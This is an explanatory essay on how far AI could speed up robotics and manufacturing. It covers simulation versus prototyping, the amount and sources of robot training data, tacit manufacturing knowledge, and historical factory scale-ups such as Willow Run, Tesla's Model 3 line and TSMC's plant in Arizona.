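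AI could suggest materials for these projects, predict how the materials would behave and work out where to put the sensors. But it would need measurements from real samples to make good predictions, and a simulation is a poor substitute for using the hardware intensively for a month. Inference Magazine therefore predicts that powerful AI would reduce how often engineers have to build and test something, but wouldn't eliminate the need.

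ARIA evidently thinks better design software would help too. Its funded projects include an automated design agent, a simulator for robot hands and a system for inventing new ones, led by Andrew Spielberg, who worked on the 30-second robot. But it is also expanding the programme to turn components into complete systems that work outside the laboratory. Somebody has to build a hand to check whether a skin and a muscle that each passed their own tests interfere with each other in it.

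### Questions for a simulator and questions for a workshop

How much of this work a computer can do depends on how well people already understand the parts. For a new robot finger, the work might divide like this:

| Question | Best source of an answer |
|---|---|
| Can the finger reach far enough without its parts colliding? | Simulation |
| How strong must the motor be to hold a given load? | Simulation, if the weights and friction are known |
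| How does a new skin respond to pressure, heat and stretching? | Samples of the material |
| Do the cables snag, and does the motor overheat inside the palm? | A prototype, after simulation has ruled out poor designs |
| Do the skin and joints still work after heavy use? | Weeks or months of wear |

Some failures occur only because a simulator leaves out facts that engineers already know. The designers of the tendon robots could stop the program from routing a cable through solid plastic, or require each motor to have a realistic size and weight. An AGI could make many such corrections without building or testing hardware.

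Other failures occur because nobody has measured the relevant property. Once someone has tested a material, every later design can use the results. Zhang and colleagues suggest using measurements from a few prototypes to correct the simulator for friction, loose tolerances and other effects it misses. AI could therefore make fast progress with ordinary motors and metals, which have already been tested, while a new artificial muscle could still need months in the laboratory.

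Tests of long-term wear are the hardest to speed up. A 1,000-hour test takes six weeks even if the machine runs day and night. Engineers can often age a part faster by making it hotter or loading it more heavily, but they need to know how heat and load affect its lifetime. For a new material, finding that out requires more tests.

### How much faster thinking helps

Amdahl's law also limits how much faster thinking can shorten a development cycle. Here p is the share of the cycle spent thinking, and building and testing take up the rest. If AI thinks s times as fast and nothing else changes, the speed-up is

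1 / (p/s + 1 − p)

As s becomes very large, p/s approaches zero, so the speed-up can never exceed

1 / (1 − p)

If a ten-week design cycle consists of six weeks of thinking and four weeks of building and testing, the share of time spent thinking, p, is 0.6, and the maximum speedup from faster thinking is 1/0.4, or 2.5 times. An AI that designed each prototype instantly would still need four weeks to build and test it.

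AI can beat that limit if it needs fewer cycles or shortens the physical work. For a project that would take people ten cycles:

| What changes | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 100 weeks | 1 |
| Thinking is ten times as fast | 46 weeks | 2.2 |
| Thinking takes no time | 40 weeks | 2.5 |
| Thinking takes no time, and five cycles are enough | 20 weeks | 5 |
| As above, and building and testing take two weeks instead of four | 10 weeks | 10 |

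In this made-up example, going from ten times human speed to infinite speed saves six weeks, while halving the number of cycles saves 20.

The share p also varies between projects. In the 30-second robot, it was close to zero by the time people were casting silicone, so a faster computer would hardly have helped them finish the robot sooner. In the CAD experiment, simulation took up about 75–85% of the time the models' tools spent running, so an AI that thought faster would also need faster simulators.

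### Testing many prototypes at once

One way to save time is to build many prototypes in each cycle. If each design has an independent chance q of working, the chance that at least one of n designs works is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that a prototype succeeds, is 10%, a company that built one prototype per cycle would need ten cycles on average. If it built ten at once, it would have a 65% chance of success in the first cycle, and with 44 the chance would be 99%. AI would make building many prototypes at once more attractive, because producing 44 different designs would cost little more than producing one.

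This works less well when engineers have to learn from one failure before they can design the next prototype. The CAD experiment gives a rough idea of the difference. Grok 4.6 solved 19 tasks with one attempt at each, 24 with eight separate attempts at each, and 36 when each new attempt could use the records of earlier ones.

The attempts took place in simulation, but the same problem would arise with real prototypes. Testing a thousand hands that all overheat for the same reason reveals little more than testing a few. Although ENPIRE's robots shared what they learned, using eight of them made the research less than three times as fast. Parallel tests are most useful for trying many different ideas or measuring how often a rare fault occurs.

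### Learning more from each test

The other way to save time is to learn more from each prototype. The 30-second robot is an extreme example, because its simulator calculated how every part of the body affected the robot's speed. Random search, also limited to ten designs, produced almost no forward movement.

Detailed results also made a large difference to the language models that designed CAD mechanisms. Here are the numbers of tasks they solved, out of 46, with different kinds of help:

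| What the model had | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the requirements | 1 | 3 |
| A simulator and advice on using it | 8 | 10 |
| Tests of each required function, with only pass or fail results | 0 | 8 |
| The same tests, with measurements and reasons for failure | 22 | 19 |

GPT-6 Astra scored zero partly because it usually stopped with more than two hours of its three-hour limit left. When given full test results, the models could make specific repairs. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 designed a gripper that worked once but left the object tipped over, so the second grasp missed it. After a test showed this, the model widened the gripper's pads and the object's support and reduced the input force, and the second grasp held.

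A simulator can output the force at every point of contact, but a physical prototype provides only the data its sensors and cameras record. An AGI could get more data from each prototype by fitting it with extra sensors, which might be much cheaper than building several more prototypes.

AI can also learn more by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or training a language model. The model or expert decided what to try and what to conclude, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for both. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 processor.

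Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, meaning it needed less than half as much processor time to reach a given score. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

If the same advantage applied to robot hardware, the 40 weeks of building and testing in the earlier example would fall to about 17. If thinking also took no time, the whole project would go almost six times as fast, with a confidence interval of about three to 11 times.

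That is far from certain, because every experiment in *TasteVal* ran on a computer. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes and gave consistent results. In a smaller test, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two older models, whose efficiency fell by roughly half. The test had only four tasks, too few to be sure of the drop. A hardware team may likewise have no quick way to score a robot hand that is supposed to last for years.

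Physical results also vary more. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score changed when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An AI that worked this way on real robot hands could easily mistake one well-assembled prototype for a better design. Better instructions might fix this, but the AI would then need to run more tests.

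The models are also getting better at predicting results, which makes some experiments unnecessary. On four of the tasks, their accuracy was about halfway between that of assuming the next score would equal the last one and the best that random variation allows. Such predictions would be most useful for familiar parts, which have many earlier results to learn from.

They would probably help less with a new kind of muscle. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either, so this doesn't show that people are more inventive. *TasteVal* mostly measured how efficiently researchers combine and adjust known methods. Engineers might improve a hand made of ordinary motors and metal in the same way.

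## How much training data robots need

Robots need a control policy, and most recent policies learn from recorded examples. Language models could start with text that people had already written, but no comparable stock of robot data exists. Potter (2026) writes in *How to Train Your Robot* that OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text in the world.

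A robot training example usually pairs the camera images and joint positions at one moment with the movement that came next. The internet has plenty of videos of people opening jars, but they don't record how hard the fingers pressed, which is Brooks's complaint about touch, or which motor commands would make a robot do the same.

"One minute of data takes one minute of real time," a researcher says in *Teaching robots*, an article from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Recording new data by teleoperation occupies a robot and a person the whole time. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of what they record is useful for training. In September 2026, Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* put the largest open dataset of robots doing tasks at 3,500 hours, less than five months of continuous recording.

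Google once tried to collect data without operators. It built an "arm farm" where robots attempted tasks around the clock, but later closed it, according to Inference Magazine.

### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

A well-known estimate of the shortage of robot training data comes from Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*. Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of recordings, which had taken slightly less than a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as the vision-language model's would take about 100,000 years.

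If the figure is right, robots need 100,000 × 8,760 = 876 million hours of data. With n robots that each record 5,000 hours a year, collecting it takes

876,000,000 / (5,000 × n)

years. A thousand robots would need 175 years, and a million robots about two months.

Data and production therefore depend on each other. A million working robots would soon supply the data, but few companies would buy a million robots that couldn't yet do useful work. Deepak Pathak of Skild AI calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem".

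Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs. Engineers can combine learned policies with older methods based on geometry and physics to make a robot reliable enough to sell, and the robot then records data while it works. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of robot data in four years. At that pace, the company would need about 18,000 years to collect 100,000 years of data, and nearly all of it would be about packages.

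### Why reading time may be a poor yardstick

Goldberg's figure is the amount of data used to train one kind of model, and nobody has shown that robots need the same amount. Much of a language model's training text covers history, law and programming, which a robot doesn't need to know to fold a towel. Developers can also start with a model already trained on internet data, so robot data has to supply only what that model lacks.

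People learn physical skills from far less than 876 million hours of experience. A 20-year-old has been awake for roughly 117,000 hours and can learn most manual jobs. This shows that 876 million hours isn't a minimum for every possible learner. It doesn't show how much data today's methods need, because people also inherit a body and a way of learning from evolution.

Counting useful information instead of reading time gives a different answer, though not a more certain one. It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* sets a target of 2 trillion tokens, the amount that trained the language model Llama 2. Successive camera frames are nearly identical, so the article counts only one useful token per frame, at ten frames a second. One robot would then need about 6,300 years of perfect data, which the article raises to 70,000 to allow for wasted time. With 1,000 robots,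 ten years of simulation for each robot-year and ten years of human video, it calculates

70,000 / (1,000 × 10 × 10) = 0.7 years.

Dividing by ten twice assumes that the benefits of simulation and video multiply. If they only add, each robot-year comes with 20 years of other data, and the project takes 3.3 years. If each frame is worth 100 useful tokens instead of one, the original 70,000 years fall to 700. The article acknowledges how much it assumes, and these guesses affect its estimate more than any measurement in it.

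### Measured gains from more data

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that a robot policy's success with new objects and in new places rose approximately as a power law in the number of objects and places it had trained on. Adding new objects and places helped more than adding demonstrations in the same places, which soon stopped improving results.

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a much larger study by a robotics company of its own model. By November 2025, Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. It trained versions of the model on different amounts of this data, then trained each version further on 16 sets of tasks. The error in predicting the next movement fell on all 16 sets as the data grew, approximately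 following

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. That is four times as much if α is 0.5, but about 1,000 times as much if α is 0.1, so a dependable trend can still be very expensive to follow.

More data also raised success rates on real robots. Like the 2024 study, Generalist found that quality and variety mattered more than volume. Performance was still improving as the data increased, which suggests that data is still a limit, although Generalist claimed in its announcement that robotics is "no longer limited by data".

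In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, which had learned from more than 500,000 hours of recordings. People had made them while wearing inexpensive devices, and none came from robots. The model then needed about an hour of robot data for each task:

| Task | No earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
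| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The company chose these tasks and reported the figures itself, and it says other tasks fell short of 99% success. GEN-1 also had better training methods than GEN-0, so the extra data explains only part of the improvement. The robots packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, which is good evidence of a failure rate well below 1% in that setup. Their run of 86 folded T-shirts is weaker evidence, because a robot that failed 3% of the time would manage it about once in 14 tries.

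The next model needed much less data for a new task. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, the model succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. With five minutes of data per task and a little more training, it succeeded 83% of the time. The tasks were short and simple, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet.

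GEN-1.5 could also adapt to unfamiliar objects. After five minutes of demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it could sweep with a banana instead. When given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl, which none of the demonstrations showed. Generalist presents these as examples and doesn't give success rates.

### Unfamiliar kitchens

A household robot has to work in homes that are not in its training data. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a model that could clean up in entirely new homes, though the company called it far from perfect. A year later, *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, reported tests of the company's newer model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were also absent from its training data. The model had to follow 14 sequences of three to six instructions, and it did significantly better than π0.5.

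The model could also combine skills it had learned separately. Physical Intelligence asked it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. After a long search, the company found only two of its own recordings involving an air fryer, both of a robot closing one, and some from a public dataset. The robot made a reasonable attempt but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company could then use those spoken instructions to train a planner that let the robot do the task alone, without anyone having to teleoperate it through the task first.

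The variety of the training data seems to have made this possible. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their robot data with the most diverse tasks, the model became substantially worse at new tasks.

### Learning from video of people

If recordings of people can replace most robot data, companies don't need a million robots to collect training data. They have started to pay for such recordings on a large scale. The startup Shift offered New Yorkers free apartment cleaning by cleaners who wore cameras in their caps. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports on another startup, Memories.ai, which pays gig workers to film physical work and says its customers include three leading AI companies.

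Robots can benefit from imprecise estimates of human hand movements taken from video. Goldberg was sceptical of video in 2025, even though YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, because he thought nobody would work out how to recover precise finger movements from flat images in the foreseeable future. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia and two universities, used 20,854 hours of video, mostly from head-mounted cameras. Software estimated the position of the wrist and fingers in each frame, with many errors, and converted them into joint angles for a human-like robot hand. A vision-language-action model learned to predict these movements, then trained on up to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task, such as separating one card from a deck or moving liquid with a syringe.

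The average score for completing a task was 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video and 0.71 with 20,000. The score gives partial credit, so 0.71 doesn't mean that 71% of attempts succeeded, and each policy usually had only ten trials per task. The error in predicting people's hand movements followed a remarkably straight line against the logarithm of the data:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

Zheng and colleagues define D as hours, but their numbers work only if D is in thousands of hours, because otherwise the error at 20,000 hours would be negative. Each doubling of the data then lowers the error by about 0.002. If this trend continued, the error would reach zero at roughly 3 million hours, but no model can predict people's movements perfectly, so the trend has to flatten before then.

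*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* lists as open questions how far the trend extends and how much it depends on a human-like hand. There is some evidence on the second question from a robot with three-fingered hands. Human video also raised its success on two tasks by more than 30 percentage points, after a little training on data from that robot.

Another group found a similar benefit in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), which kept the robot data and amount of training fixed while increasing human video in four steps from zero to 7,831 hours. Performance on four real tasks, with 20 trials per task, improved at every step.

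Collections of human video have grown quickly. *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026) lists earlier collections of 829 and 1,362 hours. Paxton (2026), in *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel*, describes a public release of 100,000 hours. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, reports that Nvidia released another 100,000 hours in November from an internal collection of a million.

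| Collection | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---:|---:|
| Largest open set of robot data | 3,500 | 0.4 |
| EgoScale | 20,854 | 2.4 |
| Lightwheel's public release | 100,000 | 11 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 |
| Nvidia's internal collection | 1,000,000 | 114 |
| Goldberg's target | 876,000,000 | 100,000 |

Nvidia's collection would have to double almost ten times to reach Goldberg's target, but enough paid workers could close the gap. Recording 876 million hours at $20 an hour would cost about $17.5 billion, and 438,000 people working full-time could do it in a year. Recording people doing their existing jobs might cost much less. If AI directed human workers through augmented-reality glasses, as in *AI 2027*, the glasses could also record data to train the robots that would later replace those workers.

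But O'Shei points out that video of this kind doesn't show the forces on the fingers or the limits of a particular robot's motors. A million more hours of video of people tightening bolts might not teach a robot how tight a bolt should feel.

### Simulation and practice

Simulation can supply exact forces and motor commands, but these may be wrong for a real robot. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Trial and error in simulation also needs guidance. Understanding AI reports that in 2017, researchers failed to train a simulated hand to hammer a nail when they rewarded only complete success. Training took 50 hours with rewards for partial progress, but about six hours with 25 human demonstrations, which also led the hand to use the hammer better.

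A simulator can also produce demonstrations itself. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a system that does this in simulated indoor scenes with varied lighting, surfaces, friction and weight. According to Understanding AI, the project generated 5,704 hours of data across 94,200 simulated environments. A real robot trained on this data could do several simple tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers left out tight insertions, cloth, rope and liquids, which are hard to simulate and common in the jobs people still do by hand.

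Robots can also learn from their own attempts, including failed ones. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used human video to train models that predict an action's result and how close it is to success. After a robot failed, these models proposed and ranked corrections, which became training data for the robot's policy. The success rate across seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81% without human intervention.

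Physical Intelligence introduced its own method for learning from experience in November 2025 and later trained its π0.7 model on recordings of robots that had learned this way. Many of these recordings contain mistakes, so people labelled them for quality. In a laundry-folding test, Ai and colleagues gradually added slower and worse demonstrations to the training data. The model kept improving when it had the labels but could get worse without them. Data that companies used to throw away may therefore be useful.

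Robots deployed in real jobs would collect data that laboratories tend to miss. It Can Think's *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that every trade has many separate problems that no blog post or video covers, each common enough that a useful robot has to handle it. A robot may need a lot of data on each problem.

### What AI researchers could change

AI might find better algorithms that let robots learn more from each recording. In some tests, GEN-1 matched its predecessor with a tenth of the task-specific data, after only five months of work by people. If new methods cut Goldberg's figure a hundredfold, a thousand robots could collect the data in less than two years instead of 175. AI could also build more accurate simulators, or work out which recordings would be most useful to collect next.

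Someone would still have to test each method on real robots, and this takes more trials than many studies run. Distinguishing a policy that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time takes about 200 trials of each. At two minutes per trial, one such comparison on one task takes about 13 hours of robot time.

AI researchers could avoid some of these trials. Zheng and colleagues found that the error in predicting human movements, which can be measured without a robot, closely tracked how well the robot later performed. A computer could therefore reject many weak ideas before they are tried on a robot. But the researchers found this by giving one method different amounts of data. An AI that searched thousands of new methods for the lowest error might find one that predicts human hand movements very well but still controls a robot poorly.

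### Could a general model learn a new robot in hours?

People who expect AI to operate robots directly argue that if a general model could learn to control an unfamiliar robot within hours, as human teleoperators do, nobody would need to collect a huge dataset for each new robot.

Physical Intelligence compared its π0.7 model with human teleoperators at folding shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. The company had plenty of data on folding shirts with a much smaller, lighter two-armed robot, but none with the large arms. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert teleoperators, with an average of 375 hours of experience, succeeded 80.6% of the time when they first tried to fold shirts with the large arms. The model gripped the cloth from straight above, whereas operators of the small robot had often tilted the gripper.

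This is good evidence that a skill can move between robots without new demonstrations. It is weaker evidence about robots a model has never trained on, because π0.7 had trained on other tasks with the large arms. GEN-1 is a better test of that, since it had not trained on any robot before its hour of robot data. But people made some of Generalist's recordings with handheld grippers, which are much more like a robot's gripper than a bare hand is.

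Both models could adapt quickly only after learning from a great deal of physical data, half a million hours in GEN-1's case. An AGI trained mainly on text might lack this background. The AGI might not need all that data, since GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model, succeeded in 41% of attempts on XDOF's two-armed robot. But companies that sell robot models still expect to need examples from each customer. When Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers in October 2026, it let them train the models further on data from their own robots.

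## Unwritten manufacturing knowledge and the record of industrial scale-up

A company that trains a robot model on its own machines can teach it things that no public dataset contains. Some of what the company's workers know isn't in its manuals either. If factories depend heavily on this unwritten knowledge, an AI that had read every textbook might still be unable to run one.

### Knowing how without being able to explain

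Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot write down. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) points out that people can ride a bicycle without knowing how they keep their balance, or while believing a wrong explanation of it. They attend to the whole performance and rely on its parts without noticing them. A batsman, for example, misses the stroke if he watches the bat instead of the ball.

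Polanyi also describes experiments in which people saw a series of nonsense syllables, some followed by an electric shock. They came to expect the shock after the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked to identify them.

People can make some tacit knowledge explicit, for example by filming a skilled worker and identifying each movement. But a pupil still has to work out how to combine the movements, mostly by practising. A neural network can also learn a skill from examples without anyone stating the rules, as in imitation learning. AI can therefore acquire tacit knowledge in principle, but it needs examples or practice.

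### A laser that nobody could build from written instructions

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how unwritten knowledge spreads. In 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. Someone who had already built the simple version of the laser could make another in a few days.

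Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned another with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. People twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed both times.

A circuit diagram for the laser shows that a capacitor connects to an electrode, but not how short the wire between them must be. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains that people working from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode.

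Experts also passed on requirements that didn't matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A second laboratory found the shape impossible to machine. A third had filed its electrodes roughly by hand, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing this information could have saved about six months and £2,000.

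A later case took much longer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a measurement of how slowly a sapphire crystal stops vibrating. Physicists in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million on the standard scale, but for about 20 years nobody elsewhere got above roughly 50 million. A team in Glasgow passed 100 million in June 1999, after visiting Moscow and twice hosting a Russian colleague.

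The crystal hung from a thread that needed a little grease. The crystal wobbled if there was too much grease, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. A published account mentioned pork fat but couldn't convey how much to use. The Russian physicist sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose.

Two cases suggest that skilled people can rediscover tacit knowledge without working alongside an expert, though it may take them a long time. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the laser, apparently through their own work. An Australian group independently reproduced the sapphire result.

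### Unrecorded details, trade secrets and practised skill

Some details go unrecorded because nobody realises they matter. AI could be better than people at finding them. A factory could put cameras and sensors at every workstation, log every setting, and have the AI look for differences between good batches and bad ones. The AI would miss anything the sensors didn't measure, such as the grease on a thread. It would also miss the effect of anything that never varied. If every laser on record had a short wire, the AI couldn't learn from the records that a long one fails.

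Firms keep other details secret. Even an academic scientist told Collins about giving visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth". An AI, however intelligent, would have to get a competitor's recipe from the firm, reinvent it or steal it. But a firm that trained an AI on its own secrets could use that knowledge in all its factories at once.

Practised skill is the hardest kind of knowledge to get from records. To learn how much grease is enough, an AI would need a robot that could sense the difference between enough and too little, and make many attempts. Developers could then copy the skill to other robots, but it would work less well if the robots differed slightly, as they did in the ENPIRE experiment.

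Engineers can also make a skill unnecessary. Collins notes that difficult experiments sometimes become routine once someone packages them as ready-made equipment. American aircraft makers did something similar on a very large scale during the Second World War.

### How much a second factory inherits

To get enough bombers, the US government had several companies build the same models. The company that designed each bomber had to teach the others how to make it. *Second Source Manufacturing* (Johnstone, 2023) uses the companies' records to study how much of one factory's experience carries over to another.

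Suppose that a factory's labour per unit falls by 20% each time its total output doubles, which is Wright's law applied to hours of work. If the first unit takes 20,000 hours, unit n takes

20,000 × n^(−0.322)

hours, so the 150th takes about 3,990. A second factory then starts making the same product. If it inherits a share r of the savings so far, its first unit takes

20,000 − r × (20,000 − 3,990)

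hours. Johnstone works through the case in which it inherits 80%. The same method gives the other rows:

| Share of savings inherited | Hours for the second factory's first unit | Equivalent unit at the first factory |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 12,000 | 5th |
| 80% | 7,190 | 24th |
| 95% | 4,790 | 85th |
| 100% | 3,990 | 150th |

A factory that inherits 95% of the savings therefore still has to repeat 65 units' worth of experience. But its labour costs start only 20% above the first factory's, and the gap then shrinks. By this measure, a small amount of missing know-how raises a new factory's costs but doesn't stop production. That fits aircraft assembly better than the laser, which produced no beam if one detail was wrong.

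The second factory can also overtake the first if it learns faster. In Johnstone's example, this happens if its hours fall by 24% rather than 20% with each doubling. An AI that learned more from each unit might achieve this even if it began with incomplete knowledge.

### Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run

In December 1940, the government asked Ford to build 1,200 B-24 bombers, as Weber (2001) recounts in *A Historical Perspective*. Construction of a huge factory at Willow Run, Michigan, began the following spring. Ford was the leading expert in mass production, but a car then had about 15,000 parts and a B-24 had 450,000, according to Assembly Magazine.

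The Ford executive Charles Sorensen promised a bomber every hour. SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2* reports that Ford's Willow Run factory assembled only 56 complete planes in 1942 and 37 in January 1943. In April 1944 it made 453, or about one per working hour, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a history by The Henry Ford museum. Ford reached its target 40 months after the government's request.

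Missing know-how caused some of the delay. *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (General Aviation News, 2020) describes how engineers from the B-24's designer had to warn Ford that workers couldn't drill slightly oversized holes in an aluminium aircraft and adjust the parts by hand, as they could with a car's steel fenders. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, adds that Ford started production later than most other airframe makers and needed more of their help than it had originally sought.

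Some of the aircraft industry's accepted knowledge turned out to be wrong. Manufacturers pressed aluminium parts with soft metal dies, which people thought were gentler on the material. Ford's switch to hard steel dies was controversial, but the steel dies proved more precise, longer lasting and safe.

Design changes also delayed production. The government kept altering the B-24, and each alteration forced Ford to update an assembly line it had built for a fixed design. Other aircraft makers had the same problem, so the Army let factories build standard planes and altered them afterwards at separate centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. An AI manager might have revised the tooling plans faster, but workers would still have had to remake the tools.

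Other shortages affected the whole industry. A bomber plant in Omaha was supposed to have all its machine tools by January 1942 but had only half. Aluminium was scarce until 1943. Turnover was so high in 1942 that companies had to hire 2,100 workers to gain 1,000.

Managers were scarce too. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees in 1938 to more than 100,000 in 1943. According to one study cited in *The Production Record*, the time needed to build management teams was one of the main limits on the expansion. AI could relieve this shortage more directly than any of the others, because a company could run as many copies of a good AI manager as it could afford.

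People at the time disagreed about which shortage mattered most. In March 1943, the chairman of the Aircraft Production Board blamed delays mainly on management, while the Army Air Forces blamed them on materials. Historians probably can't say precisely how many months AI would have saved.

Between 1940 and 1944, the aircraft industry's yearly output rose 45-fold by weight while its workforce grew perhaps 16-fold, so output per worker nearly tripled. Before the war, highly skilled mechanics had adjusted parts as they assembled each plane. Johnstone describes how companies divided this work into simpler steps and introduced more precise tools, so that inexperienced workers could do it. The new methods required less skill, so the companies didn't have to pass on everything the prewar mechanics knew.

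Ford eventually became so good at making the B-24 that by 1945 only two of the five assembly lines were still making it, at Ford's Willow Run plant and the designer's own plant in San Diego. Ford lacked important knowledge at the start but caught up within a few years with help from people who had it.

### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla had made electric cars for years when it began producing the Model 3 in July 2017. It planned to use a highly automated line to reach 5,000 cars a week by the end of that year, but it reported making 260 in the third quarter and 2,425 in the fourth. It reached 5,000 a week at the end of June 2018, about six months late.

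At first, the main obstacle was the equipment for assembling battery modules at Tesla's Nevada factory. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that a subcontractor had failed to deliver a working system and that Tesla had to rewrite the software and redesign parts of the machinery. The supplier was partly at fault, but Tesla also lacked know-how, since it hadn't found the problems before it depended on the line.

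At its car factory in Fremont, California, Tesla had automated jobs that its robots couldn't do reliably. Musk said the company had removed a complicated network of conveyor belts that didn't work. In April 2018 he called "excessive automation" a mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". Tesla added workers, and in June it opened another assembly line under a large tent, where people did much more of the work by hand. Permits and a shortage of labour seem to have mattered little, because Tesla already had a factory and could hire people to replace the machines.

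Musk later gave an example similar to the laser's needlessly precise electrodes. Robots were holding up production because they struggled to place fibreglass mats on top of the battery packs. Tesla spent time improving the robots before it asked what the mats were for. The battery team thought the mats reduced noise, while the noise team thought they protected against fire. Tesla tested a car without them, found no difference, and removed the mats.

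The Model 3's production problems are a good warning against assuming that planners can tell in advance which jobs machines will do well. They are weaker evidence about what an AGI could do, because robots in 2017 mostly repeated programmed motions. A robot that could see a crooked mat and straighten it might have kept the line moving. A more capable AI might also have checked sooner whether the car needed the mat.

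### TSMC's factory in Arizona

TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced computer chips. In May 2020 it announced a factory in Arizona that was due to start production in 2024. Construction began in 2021, but in July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, postponed production to 2025 and said there weren't enough skilled workers to install the equipment. TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Local union leaders disputed Liu's explanation and blamed the company's management of the site.

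Production began in the last quarter of 2024, slightly earlier than the revised date. TSMC soon reported that the factory's yield, the share of its chips that worked, was comparable to that of its factories in Taiwan.

C.C. Wei, who succeeded Liu as chairman, attributed much of the delay to permits and rules. He said in January 2025 that building in Arizona took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. TSMC had paid $35 million to help establish about 18,000 rules where no suitable regulations existed. Local suppliers were also lacking, so the company shipped some of its sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucked it to Arizona.

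In Asterisk, Timothy Lee suggests that moving tacit knowledge to America may be the main obstacle to making more chips there, though he says he doesn't know the industry well. The yields in Arizona count against this, at least for a company that already has the knowledge. TSMC moved its knowledge much as the laser laboratories did, by sending people. It trained hundreds of American engineers in Taiwan and brought Taiwanese staff to Arizona. A lack of know-how contributed to the delay, but Liu described a shortage of people who could install equipment, rather than people who understood how to make chips.

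### If every chip worker vanished

Lee also imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know very specific things, such as which settings prevent a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gives two replies. First, companies would profit from training AI to do what the Taiwanese workers do, so it would already have learned this work before anyone disappeared. Second, a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve through efficient trial and error.

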